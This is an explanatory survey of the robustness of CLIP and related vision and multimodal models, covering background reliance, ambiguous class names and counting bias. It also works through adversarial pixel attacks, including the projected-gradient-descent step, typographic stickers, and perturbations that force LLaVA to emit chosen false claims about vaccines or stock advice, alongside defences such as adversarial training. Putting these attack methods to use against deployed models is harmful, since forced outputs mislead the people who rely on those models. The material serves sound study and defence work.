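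Removing the background is a more direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph. They painted everything outside the animal grey, then cropped the picture around the animal and enlarged it. CLIP's gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained even without the background, and the researchers conclude that the hard photographs may be inherently harder by about 8 to 10 points.

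The 6.5-point reduction in the gap isn't a clean measure of the background's effect either, because cropping also makes small animals larger, which may have helped more with the hard photographs. With AlphaCLIP, a variant that marks the animal's outline but leaves the background visible, the gap shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2. Together, the two studies suggest that misleading backgrounds cause somewhere between a tenth and a little under half of the CounterAnimal gap.

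Backgrounds matter more clearly on Waterbirds, a test made by pasting water birds and land birds onto pictures of water and land. Greying out the background raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 83.6% to 96.0%, but this result depended on using the true label to choose among the outlined objects. When Rubinstein and colleagues chose the object without the label, accuracy rose only to 86.8%.

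### Changing the background on purpose

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test called COVAR by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. This avoids CounterAnimal's selection problem, because they did not choose the backgrounds by looking for CLIP's failures.

CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the 33,000 edited pictures than on the originals, though some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. This is stronger evidence of dependence on backgrounds than anything in CounterAnimal, where the same researchers had found backgrounds to be a minor cause. The two findings are compatible, because even the hard backgrounds in CounterAnimal are unusual but plausible, such as bare earth behind a swan, which is far less strange than a kitchen.

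Some of the 23.78 points may come from the editing, since a model that redraws the scene can also alter the object or leave artefacts. Even in this test, the researchers used their maps to attribute only 15.6% of the mistakes to the background, and confusion between similar classes remained the most common cause.

COVAR also casts doubt on the idea that larger models depend less on backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models, including three sizes of CLIP trained on the same two billion images:

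| Network | Accuracy with varied backgrounds | Share of mistakes driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 59.7% | 16.9% |
| Huge | 60.2% | 16.4% |
| Largest | 61.6% | 17.8% |

Both the first and the last of these models make background-driven mistakes on about 6.8% of all pictures. The extra size made the model slightly more accurate but no less dependent on the background. So the smaller accuracy drops of large models on CounterAnimal may reflect better recognition in general.

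Making the object smaller reduced accuracy more than most other changes did. The accuracy of a large CLIP model trained on DataComp fell from 62.2% to 32.6%, and the share of its mistakes due to the background almost doubled, from 15.7% to 30.2%. This makes sense if the model adds up evidence from the whole picture, because a small object contributes less of it. All 18 models were CLIP models, so these results don't show whether ImageNet classifiers would have done better.

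### Why captions don't teach a model to ignore snow

Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, captions don't prevent this problem, even though they usually name the animal and often leave out the ground under it.

In their setting, each picture comes down to two numbers. The first describes the animal and averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a spread of σ<sub>a</sub>. The second describes the background. It has a strength of μ<sub>b</sub> and a smaller spread of σ<sub>b</sub>, and it agrees with the class with probability *p*, which is close to 1. The model consists of linear image and text encoders trained with a simplified version of CLIP's loss. When the background contradicts the class, the error rate is at least 1 − Φ(κ), apart from a term that vanishes as the data grow, where

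$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_a^2+2-2\mu_b\,p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2)^2\sigma_a^2+(2\mu_b\,p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

and Φ(κ) is the share of a bell curve that lies below κ. Take σ<sub>a</sub> = 1, σ<sub>b</sub> = 0.5, μ<sub>b</sub> = 2 and *p* almost 1. The top of the fraction is then −1 and the bottom is 2.5, so κ is −0.4 and the model gets at least 66% of these pictures wrong. By a companion formula, it gets about 98% right when the background agrees with the class. A developer who tested only on typical pictures would see nothing amiss.

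This happens because the loss rewards any feature that helps to match a picture with its caption, and a strong, reliable background does this as well as the animal does. Training an ordinary classifier also rewards such backgrounds. The proof therefore shows that training a model to match captions doesn't prevent it from relying on backgrounds, but it doesn't show that this training increases the reliance.

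An experiment suggested the same. The researchers made pictures of objects from nine classes and gave each class its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. They then trained existing CLIP models further on these pictures, some to match captions and some to predict labels. When the background colours changed, the models trained with captions were not meaningfully more robust than those trained with labels, even if the captions had named the background colour.

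### Ambiguous names

A test designed around backgrounds will miss other kinds of association. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for unexpected associations.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few components from a large set. Theirs had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active for any image. To estimate how much component *j* contributes to a match between an image and a class name, they multiplied its activation *a<sub>j</sub>* by the rate at which the similarity *y* changes with it:

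$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each component normally contributes to true examples. Then they looked at pictures outside the class that matched its name about as well as true examples do. They flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its normal level and inspected the pictures by hand.

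The search found over 220 failure cases. In 76 of them, the class name had more than one meaning, as with "crane", which is both a bird and a machine. Another 78 involved compound names such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may match only part of the name. Text in the image was involved in 21 cases, and spurious visual cues in 57. These counts don't measure how often each failure happens in use, but they show that much of what misleads CLIP comes from the words that define its classes. A classifier trained on labelled pictures of crane birds doesn't have this problem, because the pictures define its class.

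Dreyer and colleagues measured how serious the failures were with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^{\text{true}})>s(x^{\text{distractor}})\big)$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. Suppose three photographs of the bird match "crane" with similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24, and two photographs of the machine match it with 0.28 and 0.22. The bird photograph has the higher similarity in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The researchers calculated it once with the misleading pictures as distractors and once with all other pictures outside the class. A model that does well only on the second calculation recognises the class in general but confuses it with particular look-alikes.

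Zero-shot CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers trained on the embeddings of the same image encoders, but did significantly worse on ambiguous names and on text in images. Since both methods use the same embeddings, the difference must come from the weight each classifier gives to the encoder's concepts, not from the concepts themselves. The weights also mattered when Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's encoder and lost most of CLIP's effective robustness.

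CLIP's advantage on visual cues may partly reflect the choice of distractors, a caveat similar to the one for CounterAnimal. The distractors included 50 artefacts that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. The linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet pictures, so they had likely learned these shortcuts.

Using a longer description of the class fixes some of the failures. It raised the AUROC by 0.135 for ambiguous names and 0.060 for compound names, but the change for spurious visual cues was −0.001. A longer description can clarify which meaning of "crane" the user intends, but it doesn't remove the association the model has learned between polar bears and snow.

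Such shortcuts can become dangerous when a classifier uses a concept model's embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model made for skin images. The classifier learned to treat a reddish tint as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, the share of melanomas it caught fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. A model trained to connect skin images with medical language can therefore still base a diagnosis on a pixel-level feature such as colour.

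An attacker can exploit loose associations without adding text to the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues mass-produced pictures that do this by showing things that CLIP's neurons wrongly connect with another class. The search by Dreyer and colleagues could make such attacks easier to find, since it pairs every flagged component with real photographs that the model nearly mistakes for something else.

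### When a model reports what it knows

Multimodal language models also associate objects with facts about them. For example, a model that recognises a bird may answer that it has two legs without counting them.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by altering pictures of familiar things. They gave 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards and optical illusions. They then asked five leading models of the time neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were always right about the original pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy across seven kinds of task was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the expected but wrong answer. Accuracy on the animals' legs was only 2.12%.

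These are invariance errors, in which the model keeps its answer even though the true answer has changed. The polar bear on grass shows the opposite error, where the model changes an answer it should keep.

The best models have since improved greatly on this test. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that ranks AI models, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% in October 2026. But the weakness is still common among recent models. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures in which only the number of some part differs, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting itself would not be the difficulty, and tested 16 models with reasoning switched off:

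| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. When the models were wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of all answers about pictures with a part missing, compared with 22% to 36% for pictures with a part added.

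Other studies from 2026 found failures of the same kind, though not in every test. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of original pictures but only 15.1% of altered ones. It gave the expected but wrong answer for 84.5% of the altered pictures. On altered industrial images, however, it was right 85.1% of the time.

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a chair with five legs or a furry ceramic mug, and the models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, so, as with CounterAnimal, the scores don't measure how often models fail on unusual pictures in general. They do show that models from six companies share many of the same failures.

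The vision encoder seems to preserve the count. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of such encoders, it distinguished normal from altered numbers of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Recognising the object seems to trigger the wrong answer. Removing the background from the altered pictures raised the five models' accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models identify the object from the picture and don't need the question to name it. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So did a warning that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts. Letting four of the models reason before answering added only 3.8 points on average.

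A pattern within an image can mislead a model, just as knowledge of the world can. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong counts fitted the surrounding pattern. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models' expectation came from the rest of the picture, not from having seen the grids in training.

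## Whether concepts protect against tiny pixel changes

Unlike a paper note, a grassy background or a fifth leg, an adversarial perturbation is invisible to people, so it tests whether an attacker can change the concepts a model detects without changing what the picture shows.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Suppose an attacker wants CLIP to label a photograph of a dog as a frog. For each pixel value, the attacker calculates a slope, which is the rate at which the probability of "frog" changes with that value. Together, these slopes form the gradient. One step of the standard attack, projected gradient descent, is

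$$x^{(n+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(n)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p(k\mid x^{(n)})\big)\Big)$$

Here *x*<sup>(n)</sup> is the image after *n* steps and *k* is the wrong label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount α. Π<sub>ε</sub> then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its starting value. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the untargeted form of this step, which makes the correct label less likely without aiming for a particular wrong one.

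Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 2/255 means each value can change by at most two levels.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. Many CLIP models take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose CLIP rates an image as 0.06 more similar to the right label than to the wrong one, which gives odds of about 400 to 1 for the right label. If changing a single value by one level narrows that lead by only 0.0000002, then changing all of them by two levels in the right directions erases the 0.06 lead. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the lead by only about 0.00016, because most of the changes would cancel out.

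The attack works in the same way when the encoder's last layers contain concepts. Let *s* be the image's similarity to the wrong label, *h<sub>j</sub>* a concept feature inside the network and *x<sub>i</sub>* a pixel value. If the similarity depends on the image only through these features, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

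The network computes each concept feature from pixels using simple functions such as multiplication and addition, so a program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the feature. This is true even of a frog feature that responds alike to photographs and drawings of frogs. An attacker can use these calculations to alter a dog photograph so that the frog feature responds more strongly, without drawing anything a person would recognise as a frog.

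### Stickers against pixels

About a week after OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, Stanislav Fort tried this attack on it using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes (*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*). After fewer than 100 steps, CLIP typically gave the wrong class a probability of more than 90%.

Fort's attacks also worked for labels he had not used to compute them. A picture of an airplane he altered to match "frog" also matched "toad" when he replaced the original labels with similar ones. Another, altered to match "deer", matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although attacks carried over much less well to such long descriptions. Fort concluded that the altered picture really looks like the broad concept to CLIP.

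That conclusion is plausible, but the text embeddings of "frog" and "toad" are probably close together, so moving an image towards one will tend to move it towards the other. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also found that attacks computed against a single caption template may fail when richer descriptions replace it. These attacks may only partly activate CLIP's concept of a frog.

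In March 2021, after OpenAI published the apple labelled "iPod", Fort tested the two kinds of attack against each other in *Pixels still beat text*. He handwrote the ten class names on paper, cropped them out of a scan or photograph, and pasted them onto the CIFAR-10 pictures. CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly without these labels, and all of them when each picture had the correct name pasted on.

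Fort could very easily flip CLIP's answers on these labelled pictures with changes that were hard to see, even though the object and the word both supported the right answer. He also put wrong stickers on pictures, which made CLIP report the written word, and then used a perturbation to move the answer to a third class. When he alternated between adding "TRUCK" stickers to a picture of a cat and perturbing it towards "dog", CLIP's answer matched whichever change he had made last.

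Fort then restricted where the pixels could change. One picture showed a bird with a "DEER" sticker, which CLIP classified as a deer, and the perturbation aimed for "automobile":

- When all pixels could change, CLIP gave "automobile" a probability of 98%.
- When only pixels outside the sticker could change, the probability was 96%.
- When only pixels on the sticker could change, the same size of perturbation was less effective, and CLIP could still partly read the word.

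In many other pictures, perturbing only the sticker did not change CLIP's answer. Sometimes it weakened the word's influence, which raised the probability of the real object. CLIP's ability to read text therefore seems less fragile than the rest of its vision, but Fort pointed out that the sticker covers a limited area, so an attacker has fewer pixels to change.

The perturbations stopped working when they were moved to new images. Fort cut out the "DEER" sticker that he had perturbed towards "automobile" and pasted it onto other pictures. The probabilities of both classes rose slightly, but CLIP correctly identified the object in the picture. An attacker therefore can't count on a perturbation computed for one image to work when it is printed on a sticker and used elsewhere.

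Fort showed individual examples without an overall success rate, but later tests leave little doubt that they were typical. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) attacked a medium-sized CLIP model on 16 data sets with a limit of 2/255, and its average accuracy fell from 65.60% to 0.35%. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a large CLIP model with a limit of 4/255, and its accuracy fell to zero on every data set they tested. One of these was ImageNet-Sketch, where the model had scored 61.0% without an attack, so its ability to recognise drawings gave no measurable protection against faint noise.

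Other models trained on captions were also vulnerable. Cui and colleagues asked models to pick the right caption for a photograph. SigLIP's first choice was right for 88.3% of ordinary photographs and 1.0% of attacked ones. CoCa's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 6.9%.

### Why learning concepts leaves the weakness in place

One explanation comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarises. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed photographs until a network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A dog that the network classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong, yet a new network trained on these images learned to classify unaltered photographs correctly.

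None of the new network's training images had a label that matched the visible object, so it must have learned from the perturbations. The faint patterns that make a network classify an image as a cat therefore also carry information about real cats. Such patterns are called non-robust features because they predict the label but an attacker can change them without changing what people see.

Training a model to match images with captions doesn't penalize it for using these patterns. A faint pattern that is correlated with cats helps the model pick out the caption about a cat, just as snow helps it pick out the caption about a polar bear. Even a weak cue is useful because each batch contains so many captions. CLIP, CoCa and SigLIP collapse under attack, which suggests that learning concepts doesn't remove non-robust features, although it doesn't prove that these features cause the collapse.

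Two studies from 2025 put more of the blame on how networks store what they learn. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more features if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works well on ordinary images because only a few features are active at once, but the overlap causes interference. If feature *i* has strength *a<sub>i</sub>* and direction *v<sub>i</sub>*, and all directions have length 1, then the strength that the network reads for feature *j* is

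$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is the interference that all the other features add to the reading. Suppose a "frog" feature has a small overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of those by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "frog", even though the picture looks no more like a frog.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on small networks that identified which of several classes had the most evidence in a list of numbers. They knew the true answer after any change to the input, and could control how tightly the network packed its classes. When the network packed 6 classes into 2 dimensions, gradient descent found attacks almost identical to those the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. When there were as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

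The pattern also appeared in networks trained on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the classifier and compared each attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target with the effect predicted from interference. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10, so interference explained these side effects well when the layer was very narrow but poorly when it was wider. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can too.

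Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In their small networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training on attacked inputs reduced the superposition. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they estimated superposition indirectly by how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the networks' activity. Reconstruction worked better for networks hardened against attacks, which suggests less superposition. But they couldn't change the superposition in these networks directly, so they couldn't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

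This theory reverses the usual argument for concepts, because packing more concepts into the same space may give an attacker more interference to exploit. Dreyer and colleagues, for instance, used 30,000 components to describe CLIP's embeddings, each of which contains far fewer numbers. However, neither study of superposition tested CLIP.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment are mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

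### Training CLIP on attacked images

The most successful repair is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. If *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the model with adjustable weights θ, *y* is the right answer and δ is the perturbation, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

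The inner part looks for the perturbation that causes the largest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to make even that loss small.

Training CLIP on attacked images with ordinary class labels damages its zero-shot classification. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits Mao and colleagues with finding the reason: such training breaks the match between images and texts. Their method, TeCoA, instead trains the image encoder to keep an attacked image close to the text for its class and far from the other texts. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the original version used perturbations of only 1/255 and two-step attacks, and that later researchers got better results with ten steps.

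FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, needs no labels or texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, *f*<sub>0</sub>, and trains the new one to give an attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Since the embeddings stay close to the originals, a multimodal language model can use the new encoder without retraining.

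Both methods adapt a finished CLIP model using ImageNet pictures. Wang and colleagues instead trained a model called ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start, using captioned images from the web. They compared the models with a limit of 4/255:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ObjectNet | ObjectNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
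| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

TeCoA seems to lose almost no accuracy on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet's unusual photographs it loses much of the accuracy that made CLIP attractive. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet. ΔCLIP keeps far more of its accuracy on unaltered images, and on sketches it beat OpenAI's model by 68.3% to 61.0%. ΔCLIP is also a larger network with different training data, so the gains don't come only from starting adversarial training earlier. Adversarial training also often adds 5 to 10 times the original amount of computation.

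TRAG, the method that Cui and colleagues published in October 2026, is a cheaper repair. It takes about four hours of training on two consumer graphics cards for a medium-sized CLIP. Like FARE, it penalises changes in an image's embedding, but it gives more weight to changes in directions that matter for meaning. If Δ*r* is the change in the embedding, the penalty is

$$\Delta r^{\top} M_x\,\Delta r$$

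The matrix *M<sub>x</sub>* sets the weight of each direction. To find the important directions, the researchers slightly changed the inputs to CLIP's text encoder for 1,000 class names and measured how its output changed. They gave the most weight to the names that best matched the image.

TRAG did better than the six other methods in the comparison, both with and without attacks. At 2/255, it averaged 59.60% on ordinary pictures and 35.09% under attack across the 16 data sets, compared with 57.09% and 29.34% for FARE. The results depend heavily on the size limit. Here Cui and colleagues trained and attacked each model with the same limit:

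| Size limit | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 63.66% | 44.39% |
| 2/255 | 59.60% | 35.09% |
| 3/255 | 56.35% | 28.12% |
| 4/255 | 54.55% | 22.18% |

Protecting the model at 4/255 lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 11 points from the original 65.60%, and the hardened model still fails on more than three quarters of attacked pictures. A larger CLIP network did better, scoring 70.78% on ordinary pictures and 49.54% on pictures attacked at 2/255.

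Cui and colleagues also tested directly whether TRAG benefits from information about which directions carry meaning. They replaced its penalty with one that treats all directions equally and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy under attack fell only from 35.09% to 34.44%, and ordinary accuracy from 59.60% to 58.69%. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from training on attacked images, and the information about meaning adds very little.

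The protection also varies by dataset. With TRAG at 2/255, the model kept 80.99% accuracy under attack on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as animals and vehicles, but only 11.40% on car models and 3.45% on types of aircraft. This may be because similar classes have similar text embeddings, so a smaller shift in the image embedding is enough to change the prediction. But ΔCLIP kept 88.0% on car models even at 4/255, so a model can still tell similar classes apart under attack.

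### Robust encoders inside multimodal language models

A multimodal language model inherits much of its image encoder's weakness. Wang and colleagues perturbed photographs to make LLaVA produce one of six sentences, including false claims about vaccines and advice to sell stocks. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, the attack always succeeded against OpenAI's CLIP encoder and never against TeCoA, FARE or ΔCLIP encoders. At 16/255, it succeeded in 65.0% of cases with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the most strongly hardened version of ΔCLIP, whose makers had also trained the language model on attacked images.

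Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA with several encoders and averaged its accuracy over four tests of questions about images. Their strongest attack ran in several stages with a limit of 8/255:

| LLaVA's image encoder | Ordinary images | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 0% |
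| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| CLIP trained on attacked web images from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 30.2% |

So robust encoders keep a good part of their gains. The apparent size of those gains depends on the strength of the attack, and a model may score well only because the attack was weak. For example, a simpler attack with the same limit left ordinary CLIP at 12.5% and FARE at 25.9%.

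The language model can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images but kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 36.5% and it still scored zero under attack. Wang and colleagues tried something similar and report that the model failed completely. A handwritten note leaves information about the object in the encoder's output, where a larger language model can use it, but a pixel perturbation can corrupt that output before the language model receives it.

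Malik and colleagues argue that training on attacked images with captions, rather than with labels, is the critical factor. An encoder trained on attacked ImageNet pictures with plain labels scored 10.1% under the strongest attack. But it was also smaller and trained on much less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

A much simpler defence is to add random noise to the picture before giving it to the model. With ordinary CLIP inside LLaVA, this raised results under attack from near zero to levels comparable with hardened models. The noise moved the attacked image's features back towards those of the clean image, increasing their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence held when the attacker allowed for noise by averaging over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to attackers who know the whole system and can adapt to it.

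### Hardened models and written words

Training models to resist tiny pixel changes does not seem to protect them against misleading text. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained this way, four FARE and two TeCoA, on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached. These models scored 31.6%, lower than ordinary CLIP models. They also did worse on ImageNet-A, so they may have scored lower partly because they are worse at recognizing objects in general, rather than because they are more likely to follow the text.

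Hardened encoders also make LLaVA worse at questions that require reading. In tests by Malik and colleagues, replacing ordinary CLIP with FARE reduced accuracy on such questions from 42.9% to 31.0%. The model can probably still read large, clear letters, so its poorer reading may not protect it from misleading labels. Such letters also change pixels far more than the limit used in adversarial training allows, so the training doesn't teach the model to ignore them.

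When Wang and colleagues attacked their hardened LLaVA models with pixel changes of up to 16/255, the sentence that the attacker wanted seemed to appear, at least in part, as writing in the perturbed images. The attack algorithm only followed the gradient and had no instruction to write anything. The researchers suggest that adding typographic attacks to the training might make the models even more robust, but they left that experiment for future work.

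## How models that predict pixels compare

Models that generate images are trained only to predict pixels, so we might expect them to depend on fragile detail more than CLIP does. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are a good test of this. To train one, researchers add random noise to a picture, give the network a label or caption for it, and have the network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it.

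### How a diffusion model classifies

The same network can classify images, because the right label makes it easier to tell the noise from the picture. It takes four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Have the network predict that noise once under each possible label.
3. Measure how far each prediction is from the noise that was really there.
4. Repeat with fresh noise of different strengths, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

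In symbols, if ε is the noise and *t* its strength, the noisy image and the chosen label are

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network's prediction, ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger, and *w<sub>t</sub>* sets how much each noise level counts. A low average error means the image is probable given that label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that the most probable label is the one that gives the image the highest probability.

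Take the picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, with these invented errors:

| Label | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.516 | 0.232 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| Elephant | 0.510 | 0.243 | 0.072 | 0.275 |
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.244 | 0.068 | 0.277 |

Under light noise the skin is still visible, so "elephant" gives the best prediction. Heavy noise hides the skin but not the outline, and "cat" gives the best prediction on average. Most of the picture is about equally hard to predict under any label, so the errors are close together, and only the differences between them affect the answer.

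### Shape preference and human-like mistakes

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. Two are diffusion models: Imagen, which works directly on pixels, and Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image. The third, Parti, instead predicts an image piece by piece, which gives the probability of the image directly.

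The researchers used 17 sets of difficult images, including sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs, which 90 people had also labelled in a laboratory. They compared the three models with CLIP, 52 other models and ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion parameters. Agreement with human errors is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match:

| Model | Choice of shape over texture | Accuracy | Agreement with human errors |
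|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

All three generative classifiers come close to people's 96% preference for shape. Imagen's mistakes also matched people's more closely than any other model's did, though people's mistakes match one another's far more closely still. The advantage in accuracy is less clear. Imagen tied with CLIP when CLIP had 80 prompts, and ViT-22B beat both. The generative classifiers did much worse than people on rotated images, and Imagen did badly on images that kept only fine detail.

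Much of the preference for shape may come from the noise used to train diffusion models. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise. It then chose shape 57% of the time, up from 21%, and 78% when they added noise to the test images too. But its accuracy on the difficult images hardly changed with noise only in training, at 57%, and fell to 43% with noise in the test images as well. So a classifier can prefer shape without generating images, and that preference alone doesn't make it robust.

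These models also use concepts, because they receive the class names through text encoders. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that differences in text encoder, model size and training data may have affected the results.

### Spurious features without captions

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using diffusion models as generative classifiers and training them with class labels but no text. They trained a new model from scratch on each of four image collections and compared it with ResNets also trained from scratch. Some of the ResNets used methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. The researchers gave none of the methods information about which cue was misleading.

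The table gives accuracy on the hardest images. For Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, these are the images in the group on which a model did worst, such as water birds on land or blond men. For the tissue slides, they are the images from a hospital that supplied no training images.

| Collection | Standard training | Best method against spurious features | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
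| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The diffusion classifier came first every time, but its lead varied widely. Its large gain on Waterbirds isn't effective robustness, because it also did better on ordinary Waterbirds images and its results lie on the same trend as the ResNets'. On CelebA, its results did lie above the trend. The classifier also relied on a ready-made network, trained on other pictures, to compress the images. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple compression method fitted only to Waterbirds, its Waterbirds score fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost double the ResNets' score. On the tissue slides, the same change improved the result.

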